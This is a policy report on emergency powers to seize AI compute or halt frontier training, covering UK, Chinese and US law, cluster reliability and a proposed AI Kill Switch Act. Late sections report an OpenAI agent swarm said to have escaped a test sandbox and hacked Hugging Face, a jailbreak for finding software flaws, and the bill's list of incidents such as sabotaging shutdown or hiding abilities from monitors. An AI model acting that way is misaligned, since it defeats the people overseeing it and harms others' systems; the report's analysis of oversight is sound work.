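The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers much broader powers. An emergency can be an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or terrorist act that threatens the country's security. Damage to welfare includes loss of life and disruption to communications, transport, health services, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. The event can take place abroad, so a dangerous AI system running in another country could count as an emergency if it threatened serious harm in Britain.

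Ministers can then make emergency regulations, usually through a formal order by the King. Within limits, the regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament could do. The 2004 Act specifically mentions requisitioning, confiscating or destroying property, "with or without compensation", and prohibiting specified activities. Ministers could use the Act to take over a data centre's computing capacity or to order a halt to a training run, and few democracies have a law that covers both so plainly.

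Ministers can make emergency regulations under the 2004 Act only if the need is urgent and existing laws are too slow or too weak, and each measure must be proportionate to the emergency. Regulations expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones, and they lapse seven days after reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, which protects property, so a government that confiscated £1 billion of accelerators without paying would struggle to defend that in court, even though the 2004 Act appears to allow it.

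The penalty for disobedience is a fine or up to three months in prison. Physical enforcement might deter a large company more, since the police could enter the building.

No government appears to have used these emergency powers since Parliament passed the Act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new statute instead. That suggests that in an AI crisis they would also look for a more specific law or ask Parliament to pass one quickly.

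The government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and in November 2025 it introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which included a more specific power over them. As introduced, the bill brought larger data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let a minister direct regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangered national security, for example by making an operator isolate hacked equipment. Because the power depends on a threat to the operator's systems, it would be a poor basis for stopping a training run that was secure but dangerous for other reasons.

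Britain also has a strong power over ownership. In 2022 it ordered Nexperia to sell most of a chip factory in Wales, under a law on investments that threaten national security. That law applies to acquisitions, so it would not let ministers take over a data centre's computing time for three months.

### China

China's National Defense Mobilization Law took effect in July 2010. The standing committee of the legislature, the National People's Congress, decides on mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can act first and then report to the committee.

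Once mobilisation begins, governments at county level and above can requisition "civilian resources" if state reserves cannot meet the need in time. The law defines these as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organisations or individuals use for production, services or daily life. A data centre and its accelerators fit that definition easily, whereas American government lawyers would have to argue that a data centre is a "factory". The exemptions cover family homes, personal necessities, kindergartens, care homes and similar places, but not cloud companies.

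Every organisation must accept a requisition. The authorities must return the property promptly after use. If they cannot restore it, or the requisition causes direct economic loss, the owner is entitled to compensation under state rules. An AI company might recover the cost of damaged servers, but "direct" loss probably would not include profits it missed because a rival released a better model first.

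During mobilisation, the state can also impose special controls on whole sectors, including telecommunications, energy supply and information networks. Officials could use these controls to restrict or shut down a data centre without taking possession of it.

China's 2010 law does not mention data centres or AI, and no published national policy appears to explain how officials would requisition computing capacity. This is only weak evidence that no plans exist, because local authorities already have to supply statistics for mobilisation planning, and military plans may well be secret. The state also needs the law less than a Western government would, because state-owned telecom companies run many of China's data centres. As the owner, the state can give these companies instructions in peacetime, without compensation rules applying.

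### Foreign operators on home soil

All these laws work best when the building, the equipment and the company are in the same country, but often they are not. International law recognises a state's authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad, so when an American company runs a data centre in Germany, both governments can claim authority over it.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is, using public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024.

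| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company, in countries other than China | 10% | 11% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies ran relatively few projects, but those were much larger than average. They accounted for 56% of the value of projects with a reported AI use. The true figures could be quite different, because Richardson and colleagues had to use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and could not identify the operator for more than a third of the total value. If American companies ran all of that, their share would be 84%. Chinese projects are probably undercounted.

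According to an industry estimate cited by Richardson and colleagues, 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government has some claim to authority over about 76% of the total. This is only a rough guide because it mixes capacity with investment, but no other government has a claim to nearly as much.

A government can claim authority over computing resources without controlling them. Suppose an American cloud company runs 20,000 accelerators near Amsterdam. During a cyberattack, the Dutch government orders the company to keep them working for Dutch hospitals, while the US government wants the same capacity for an American defence contractor. The US government could not enforce a priority rating in the Netherlands, but it could pressure the company's headquarters, as it did with 3M during the pandemic.

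The company would then have to choose which government to obey. If it obeyed the US government, the Defense Production Act might protect it from a lawsuit in an American court, but a Dutch court would not have to honour that protection. If it obeyed the Dutch government, it would risk angering its home government, which is probably also a major customer.

The EU Chips Act partly addresses this problem for semiconductors. A company in the EU that receives a foreign government's priority order must tell the Commission. If the order would significantly affect critical sectors, the Commission can respond with an order of its own. European officials therefore learn of the conflict, but the Act doesn't settle which order takes precedence. The EU has no equivalent rule for cloud capacity.

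The host government can send police to a data centre, stop lorries at the gate and cut the electricity. But the operator controls the accounts, the software and most of the expertise, so a government that took the building by force might find the machines hard to use. The host is therefore in a much stronger position in a dispute over whether the data centre may keep running than when it needs the operator's cooperation to run its own work there.

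China has largely avoided the problem at home by requiring foreign cloud brands to work through Chinese operators. For example, a local company, 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's cloud service in China. Other countries could impose a similar rule, but they would need local companies able to run the services. Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries where American companies accounted for all the investment they could link to an American or Chinese operator, and eight where Chinese companies did. Even with a requisition law as broad as China's, a government in one of those countries might still have to negotiate with a foreign company before it could use the machines.

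## Whether seized compute works without its owners

A government that takes over a data centre still has to run it. Officials who seized plants during the world wars usually kept the existing managers, and other workers could have learned to run most of the machines. An AI cluster is harder to run after a seizure because it breaks down often, some of its software comes from a single company, and the people who understand it can resign.

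One site may also involve several companies. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) classifies about 40% of data centres as "colocation", where one company runs the building, power and cooling and others bring their own hardware. Officials who seized such a building might need the landlord's technicians, a cloud company's engineers and an AI developer's researchers.

### What a cluster needs besides chips

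The table assumes that officials control the site but its owner refuses to help.

| What the cluster needs | Take, replace or request? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Power, cooling and backup generators | Take | Outside suppliers must keep delivering electricity, water and diesel |
| Scheduling software, which assigns jobs to chips | Replace | Free versions exist, but a new crew has to adapt one to the site |
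| Network configuration | Take, with the administrators' passwords; otherwise replace | Rebuilding it could take weeks |
| Compilers, which turn a program into instructions for the chip | Take the installed copy; request any changes | Only Google can fix parts of the compiler for its TPU chips |
| Encryption keys | Request | Nobody can recreate a missing key |
| Spare parts | Take the stock on site, then buy more | The parts that fail most may be scarce |
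| Vendor support | Request, or require through a rated order | Outsiders may lack the tools and designs for a repair |
| Staff | Request | They can resign |

Power and cooling are the easiest parts of a seized data centre to keep running. Pilz and Heim list skilled personnel among the minor bottlenecks to the data centre industry's growth, which suggests that a government could find people to do this work. But Pilz and Heim were describing the whole industry, and most data centres are much simpler than a frontier training site.

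A lack of encryption keys could immediately prevent the government from using the data on seized machines. Cloud companies normally encrypt stored data, and they may keep the keys at another site or let customers hold their own. If nobody hands over the keys, officials can wipe the drives and reuse the hardware, but they lose the model weights, training data and checkpoints. A court could order the company to produce its keys and fine it for refusing, but this could easily take up much of a 90-day seizure.

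The network presents a different difficulty, because a crew that did not know its layout could easily make the cluster much slower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Meta engineers Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), describes one of the largest such networks. Each building has three layers of switches, and further links connect the buildings into a single cluster. A signal between GPUs in different buildings takes 30 times as long as one between GPUs in the same rack, so the engineers keep the most delay-sensitive communication within one building. Officials who seized only one building would get only part of the cluster.

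A government would have the best chance of running a seized cluster without its owner if the cluster used Nvidia chips and belonged to a company that rents them out. Thousands of engineers elsewhere know the chips, and Nvidia's programming tools are free to download. Google's data centres would be much harder to use, because Google designs the chips, writes the compiler and runs its sites with an in-house scheduler that few outsiders have operated.

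### How often large clusters fail

In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). In this kind of training, each chip has to wait for the others before continuing, so one faulty chip can stop them all.

If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour (3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ 100,000 = 0.51 hours). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites the same figure. Even very reliable parts would not help much at this size. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 network links that each last five years on average. The first would typically fail in less than half an hour.

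Meta's newer data suggest that failures may rise faster than the number of chips, perhaps because a bigger cluster needs more equipment to connect its buildings. A training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day at eight GPUs to a server. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at only 18 minutes.

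Faulty processors used to be the main cause of interruptions at Meta, but they now account for only 7.4%. Memory faults are now the largest group, at 23%. The processors' share fell because engineers learned to fix particular faults and remove bad GPUs quickly, experience that a new crew would not have.

Restart time matters as much as the number of failures. On 32,000 GPUs, Meta spent 95% to 97% of the time on useful training. On 100,000 GPUs, restarting the whole cluster took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Meta then wrote software that divides the cluster into groups, so that healthy groups keep training while a broken one restarts. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay to three minutes, which would raise useful training time to 80%.

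A government crew without such software might need an hour to find a fault and restart. On Meta's 16,384 GPUs, with a failure every three hours, the crew could still train for about two thirds of the time. On 100,000 GPUs, the next failure would usually arrive before the crew had recovered from the last. The crew would do better to split the machine into six smaller clusters than to attempt a single run on all of it.

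Some faults do not stop the job. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. At Meta, corrupted or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions of the 32,000-GPU job, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the fault had damaged 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters. An inexperienced crew might spend weeks training a model without noticing the damage.

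Seized servers would also need repairs. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of those failures required vendor repairs. If that share of servers failed each month and nobody repaired them, between 6% and 14% would be out of action after 90 days. A government could tolerate that loss if it only wanted to run many separate jobs.

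### Three aims with different needs

How much the owner's absence matters depends on what the government wants the machines for.

| Aim | What it takes | Prospects without the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the machines idle | Guards and control of the power supply | Good |
| Run an existing model | Readable weights, software to serve the model, and a modest crew | Fair, and better with a freely published model |
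| Train a new frontier model | All of that, plus data, training code, researchers and fast recovery from faults | Poor within a few months |

**Keeping seized machines idle** takes almost no technical skill. Officials could switch off the power and send the engineers home. The main cost is compensation, which the government would owe for the time it held the machines even if it never used them.

**Running a model** is far less vulnerable to failures than training one. A trillion-parameter model of two terabytes fills the memory of 25 H100s, so four servers with 32 GPUs in total can hold a copy and have some memory left for processing requests. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could hold about 3,100 copies, and if one chip fails, only the copy using it stops. The government could use a freely published model and free software to serve it. To run the owner's own model, it would need the weights in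 readable form, which again requires the keys.

**Training a new frontier model** involves all of these difficulties. The developer may keep its training data and code at another site, and its researchers decide what to do when a run goes wrong. Smaller projects, such as adapting an existing model to a particular task, are much more realistic. At Meta's recent interruption rate, a job using 1,000 GPUs would be interrupted only about once every three or four days.

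### Whether engineers can be made to work

The DPA's priority power does not apply to employment contracts. A cloud company that receives a rated order must find staff to do the work, but its engineers can still resign.

The Constitution also protects these workers through the Thirteenth Amendment, which forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that in effect threatened workers with prison if they took an advance on their wages and then quit. Congress respected this limit even in wartime. The Smith–Connally Act made it a crime to encourage a strike in a seized plant, but it did not punish a worker merely for stopping work.

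Military service is the main exception, since the Court upheld the draft in 1918. In May 1946 President Truman asked Congress for power to draft railway workers who were striking against the government. The House agreed the same day by 306 votes to 13, but the strike ended and the Senate rejected the proposal. A President who wanted to draft data centre engineers today would also need authority from Congress, because the general power to draft expired in 1973. The courts might then have to decide whether running a commercial data centre counts as military service.

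Conscripting engineers, even lawfully, would be a poor way to staff a cluster, because an unwilling engineer could work slowly or fail to report a fault, and officials would struggle to prove it.

Paying people is more promising. The government could offer bonuses to staff who stay, or hire engineers from other companies. H.R. 7688, the bill to renew the DPA, would let agencies spend the Act's funding on recruiting and keeping workers in "defense-critical occupations". It would also revise the National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of volunteers from private industry. The Congressional Research Service explains that "private persons with unique expertise" could train in advance and work temporarily for the government in an emergency. An AI unit of the reserve could include people who have run large clusters, though their employers would probably want them back during the same crisis.

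### Who else could run the machines

The government already has some of the skills it would need. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, runs El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 44,000 AMD accelerators. Slurm, a free scheduling program that many AI clusters use, began at the same laboratory. Universities also have experience. According to Government Executive (2026), the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the Texas Advanced Computing Center will lead a new operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing.

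These institutions could supply a good core team for a seized cluster, but they have their own machines to run. Their supercomputers also mostly run scientific simulations, and the manufacturers help install and maintain them. A team from Livermore would probably learn an unfamiliar Nvidia cluster fairly quickly, but it would have more trouble with Google's chips or with a training run that only the developer's researchers understood.

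Leaving the operator in charge avoids most of this trouble. The government could take legal possession and tell the company to keep operating, as it did at many wartime plants, or it could place a rated order. Either way, the engineers would keep their employer, their tools and their pay. The arrangement works best when the company controls everything the job needs, which Nexperia's Dutch headquarters did not.

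Automation also reduces the number of experts needed. Meta has a program that collects data from every GPU in a job and looks for the cause of a stoppage. Each full analysis takes less than five seconds. Meta's engineers tested the program by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. The tests used hundreds of GPUs per job, so they are only partial evidence of how well the program would work on much larger clusters.

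AI agents can now do some of the remaining work, such as reading error logs, writing repair scripts and adapting software to a new site. A small outside crew can therefore do more than it could have in 2024. But agents need passwords just as engineers do, and a person still has to replace a broken memory module. The companies whose machines the government might seize also supply many of the best agents, and could withdraw the service unless a contract or an order prevented it.

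With all this help, a government could plausibly get a medium-sized Nvidia cluster running within weeks, though that estimate is uncertain because nobody appears to have tried it on a commercial AI cluster. Training a frontier model on 100,000 GPUs would be much harder, since even Meta needed new software to do it efficiently on machines it already knew.

### The pandemic computing consortium

The United States has more experience borrowing computers from willing owners. In March 2020, government agencies, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give researchers free access to powerful machines. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) reports that by October 2021 the consortium had 43 members and more than 600 petaflops of capacity. It had reviewed over 180 proposals and supported more than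 100 projects, including work on the structure of the virus, possible drugs and the delivery of medical supplies.

A petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. If the figure refers to 64-bit numbers, as is usual for supercomputers, the consortium's total equaled about 9,000 H100s. That was a lot of computing power for science in 2020, but it is less than a tenth of a large AI training cluster today.

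The consortium set up its procedures within a week, mainly because it could borrow the National Science Foundation's system for reviewing research proposals. Researchers applied through a single website, reviewers judged the science, and the consortium matched each project with a suitable machine. The owners' staff kept running the computers and helped new users get started.

This speed had drawbacks. The members had no formal partnership agreements, so the consortium supported only research that its users could publish. That made it hard for companies with secret drug formulas and agencies doing classified work to take part. Other scientific projects had to wait while their usual machines were used for research on the virus, and the extra work was a heavy burden on staff. The council also thought that the consortium could have done more for patients if it had involved health agencies earlier.

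Joining was voluntary, and nearly everyone wanted to help with the emergency. A cloud company might be less generous if the government needed 20,000 accelerators for a military project while paying customers were waiting for the same machines.

### A reserve modelled on airlines

The same 2021 report proposed a permanent successor, the National Strategic Computing Reserve. Its members would sign agreements before a crisis, and a small programme office would decide how to match users with machines. The office would hold at least one exercise a year, and a separate federal body would approve the rules for activating the reserve. Commercial cloud companies could join in return for reimbursement.

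The office and a shared software platform would each cost an estimated $2 million a year, and the computers would cost far more. The council suggested giving participating agencies 20% more computing capacity than they normally needed. The agencies could use the extra capacity for everyday work but would have to release a much larger share of their systems in an emergency.

One of the council's models was the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s. Airlines promise aircraft to the Defense Department and in return become eligible for its peacetime passenger and cargo business. When the department activates the fleet, the airlines still fly and maintain their own planes. The department has activated it only three times: for the Gulf War, for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021, when it called on 18 aircraft from six airlines.

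An equivalent for compute would solve the staffing problem in the same way. Suppose a cloud company with 100,000 accelerators promises to provide 20,000 of them, with engineers, within 48 hours. If the government used them for 90 days at $2 an hour each, it would pay $86.4 million. The company could reclaim the machines from customers who pay less for capacity that it may withdraw at short notice, an arrangement many cloud companies already offer.

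The incentive may be weaker than it is for airlines, because the promise of some government business is worth less when private customers want every available accelerator. The reserve would also need to enforce its agreements. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, told the council that providers should not be able to opt out once their machines matched a need.

The reserve has made slow progress. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a meeting in August 2024 at which 20 experts, mostly from government, discussed how the reserve would respond to a gas leak in the Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. The reserve was not yet operating, and the participants had not settled which crises it should cover or whether it should support research, emergency operations or both.

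Legal authority was a bigger obstacle than technology. Agencies thought they could connect their systems fairly quickly if they tried hard enough. But getting permission to share machines or data could take months and might require an act of Congress or a presidential order, even during a crisis. NASA, for example, said it would need emergency authority to give its resources to people who were not already in its systems. The exercise included no private companies, so it is weak evidence of how a cloud company would respond.

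A pilot office now exists, and its members include the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health. The latest activity listed by NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, is a workshop in March 2025. The reserve does not appear to have become operational since then.

### Agreements between competitors under section 708

If rival cloud companies agreed among themselves who would supply the government and who would serve the displaced customers, they could break antitrust law. Section 708 of the DPA gives them a way to do this legally. Under the U.S. Code, the process has these main steps:

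1. The President, or a senior official he has authorised, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programmes.
2. The official consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), normally at least ten days before approaching any company, and gets the Attorney General's approval.
3. Officials and companies develop the agreement at meetings that the government announces seven days in advance and records word for word.
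4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose.

The agreement then lasts five years, and the government can renew it. If an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure, the President can personally let officials skip the advance consultation in the second step. The other steps could still take weeks, so cloud companies would be wise to finish an agreement before they need it.

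A company that follows the agreement can use it as a defence in an antitrust case if it proves that its actions fell within the agreement's scope. The defence fails if the government was not actively supervising the agreement, or if the company acted to violate antitrust law. Two cloud companies could share out emergency work under an approved plan, but they could not use the meetings to fix prices for ordinary customers.

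Section 708 also gives a company a defense if customers who lose their machines sue for breach of contract. The company can argue that it broke the contract mainly because of action it took under the agreement during an emergency. It must still do what it can to limit the customers' losses. This protection is narrower than the one section 707 gives a company filling a rated order, but it does not require the government to issue an order first.

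Agencies have used these agreements in several industries. The FTC cites shipping companies that agree to make vessels available to the Defense Department in a military emergency. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency made agreements with medical suppliers to share information. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) approved a revised agreement for the Energy Department's consortium of nuclear fuel companies.

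No such agreement appears to exist for AI compute. An agreement could set out which companies would provide accelerators first, how they would move customers between sites, and which engineers and spare parts they would lend each other. Lending engineers would be especially useful if an attack destroyed one company's data centres, since its staff would be free to work elsewhere. Joining would remain voluntary, so the government would still need contracts like the airlines' to rely on a fixed number of machines.

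## Whether a government could halt frontier training

A government that only wants to stop a training run needs legal authority for the order and a way to check that the developer has obeyed, but not engineers, passwords or spare parts. No US statute appears to expressly authorize officials to halt the training of an AI model, so government lawyers would have to argue from older laws. Their best precedent is the government's closure of most of the country's gold mines in 1942.

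### The gold mine order

In the summer of 1942 copper mines were losing skilled miners to the draft and to better-paid work in shipyards and aircraft factories. The Army pressed the War Production Board to close the gold mines, hoping that their workers would move to copper. On 8 October the board issued Limitation Order L-208, which required all but small gold mines to close. Owners had to start immediately, stop breaking new ore within seven days and stop nearly all other work within 60, but they could keep the tunnels safe and the machinery in repair.

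The order's preamble mentioned only a shortage of materials, although earlier orders had kept gold mines from buying most new equipment. The board had no power to send anyone to a copper mine, and its own mining experts had warned that few gold miners would go. According to the Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956), no more than 100 gold miners moved to other mines and stayed for at least a year. The board nevertheless kept the order in force until 30 June 1945.

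Several owners sued for compensation. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, ruled that the order had temporarily taken their right to mine. The government thought it might owe $30 million to $60 million if that ruling stood. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton wrote that the government had not occupied or used the mines and did not need the gold, but only wanted the mines to stop using up equipment and labour. He added that temporary economic restrictions were "insignificant" compared with the uncompensated loss of life in war.

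### How far a training run resembles a mine

A training run also uses scarce machines and skilled people that others want. If the government ordered a developer to stop a run in wartime so that its chips could go to military work, the order would look much like the one in the gold mine case. Seizing a large cluster for 90 days could cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars in rent, but halting the run for the same period might cost it nothing, even though the developer would lose just as much training time.

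In peacetime the developer would have a better chance of compensation. The Supreme Court relied heavily on the war, and it accepted that a regulation can become a taking if it reduces the value of property enough. But the claim would be weaker if the developer could use the idle chips for inference or rent them out. A mine owner had no comparable way to earn money from a closed mine.

Delay would hurt the developer more than it hurt the gold mines. The gold was still in the ground when the order ended after nearly 33 months, but after a delay that long, a half-trained model and many of the chips would be out of date.

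The government's motive might also differ. The War Production Board did not consider gold dangerous, but officials might halt a training run because they feared the finished model. That fear could help them resist a claim for compensation, since the Supreme Court cited an 1887 decision that let Kansas ban the making of alcohol without paying the brewers. But the same fear would make the order harder to base on a law about allocating scarce resources, because a shortage would not be the real reason for it.

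### The Defense Production Act as a basis for a halt

The board issued L-208 under a statute that let the President allocate materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. Section 101 of the DPA uses almost the same words but also covers services, and section 101(a) does not require a shortage, as the wartime law did. Government lawyers could argue that when Congress reused this language in 1950, it knew that officials had closed an industry under it. They could add that the Supreme Court later called L-208 "lawful regulation".

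The developer would answer with the Court of Claims' reading of the wartime statute. The court reasoned that to allocate means to distribute, so L-208 did not allocate machinery by forbidding owners to use what they already had, because it did not send the machinery to anyone else. Even Chief Judge Jones, who dissented for the government in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, conceded that the statute did not authorise the paragraph of L-208 that required the mines to close. He thought the government could have forbidden the mines to use critical materials, which would have closed them anyway.

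The lower court's reading has little authority because the Supreme Court reversed its decision, but the justices were deciding whether the government had to pay and did not discuss what "allocate" means. L-208 is also an isolated precedent. Justice Felix Frankfurter's dissent quoted a congressional report that called it "the only Government order closing a productive industry".

Jones's distinction suggests that officials should write a halt order as an allocation of chips, because an order that only told a developer to stop training would be easy to challenge. An order would look like a real allocation if it barred the developer from using 100,000 scarce accelerators for training and sent them to defence projects that needed them. But if the armed forces didn't need the chips and officials simply wanted to delay a dangerous model, the chips would stand idle or go back to running chatbots,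 and the developer could make the same objection as the mine owners.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), describes two less direct methods. The government could allocate chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of frontier models. They call this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the Act and think it unlikely.

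Critics of Biden's reporting order argued that the Act is about production and cannot support restrictions. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing because safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. Their argument is a good defence of an order to test a model or report the results, but it does little to justify an order to stop making one. Ball and Frazier doubt that the Act could even force developers to submit their models for testing, since most models have little connection to a specific defence effort. Under the major questions doctrine, a court would probably want clearer words than "upon such conditions" before letting a President stop an entire industry's most important work.

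A general ban on frontier training under the Act would therefore probably fail in court. A short-term order against one training run would have a better chance, especially in wartime or if the model was already attacking critical infrastructure, which the Act's definition of national defense covers. Even that power could lapse on 11 December 2026, when Title I is due to expire.

Other emergency laws apply in narrower circumstances. IEEPA requires a foreign interest in property, section 706 of the Communications Act requires a war or threat of war before the President can close wire facilities, and the Energy Secretary's power over electricity requires a grid emergency. A President who acted without any statute would have to contend with *Youngstown*, in which the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of steel mills without authorization from Congress.

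### President Trump's claim that existing law is enough

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies should slow down.

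Trump replied two days later that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. He later named the DPA as one source of that power. Phillips reports that experts warned these Cold War laws had never been tested against frontier models. As an example, Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The clearest case is a June order from the Commerce Department, which relied on export law.

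### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). LBC reports that Amazon's cloud business, at Anthropic's request, cut off "all users in all regions".

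The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could help someone find software flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, publicly known flaws, and it said other companies' models could find them too.

The government never published the order or named the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but one covering every foreign national in the world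 was unprecedented.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return the next day. The public had been without both models for nearly three weeks.

The order restricted access to finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones. A similar order about an unfinished model could slow its training, because showing controlled software or data to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. The developer's foreign researchers would have to leave the project, but its American staff could continue. An American company training a model on American chips with American staff may not be exporting anything.

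On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary tests of new models. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days of classified testing before they release it to other trusted partners. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are jointly responsible for the testing, and the Commerce Department has only a consultative role. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Commerce acted against Anthropic before the new process could have started.

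A developer is formally free to release its model over the testers' objections, but few would feel safe doing so after the June letter. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime".

Neither order gives officials much control over a training run in progress. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* warns that the most capable models are undisclosed, available only to a company's own staff, and untested by the government. The institute wants developers to disclose such models whatever their stage of development.

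### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut their systems down. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

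- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

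None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model weights, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed the order.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

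The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, about four times the daily cost of renting 100,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each. It would therefore be a much stronger deterrent than the DPA's. The Secretary could impose it only after notice and a chance for a hearing, but the Attorney General could go to court sooner.

The bill fits finished models much better than models in training.

| What the bill requires | Whether a run in progress meets it |
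|---|---|
| The system's development used more than $100 million of computing power | Yes, after about 21 days on 100,000 GPUs at $2 an hour |
| The company offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it the previous year | Unclear if the company has released earlier models, and no if it has released nothing |
| A covered incident has already happened | Only if the model has done something alarming outside structured testing |
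| The order is a proportionate response, such as stopping inference or shutting the system down | Probably, although the bill does not mention training |

The second requirement is the main problem. If "such technology" means the particular model, an unreleased model can never qualify, because nobody outside the company has used or paid for it. If it means any system above the $100 million threshold, a company such as OpenAI would qualify through the models it already sells. The bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of passage. That rule could settle the question, though a developer might challenge it if it went too far beyond the text.

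The testing exception could also cause disputes. Lieu's office presents the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the bill addresses, but also says the OpenAI model had escaped from a testing sandbox. OpenAI could therefore argue that the attack happened during structured testing. The government would have the stronger argument, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken into another company's systems has left that environment.

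If an order did cover a training run, a command to stop inference might halt part of the training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing those attempts is inference, so this training cannot continue without it. The earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed body of data, could continue unless the order also required the company to shut the system down.

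The bill would not let officials stop a training run merely because they expected the finished model to be dangerous. It would probably not have authorised the June order either. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak had caused no harm, and the model had done what its users asked.

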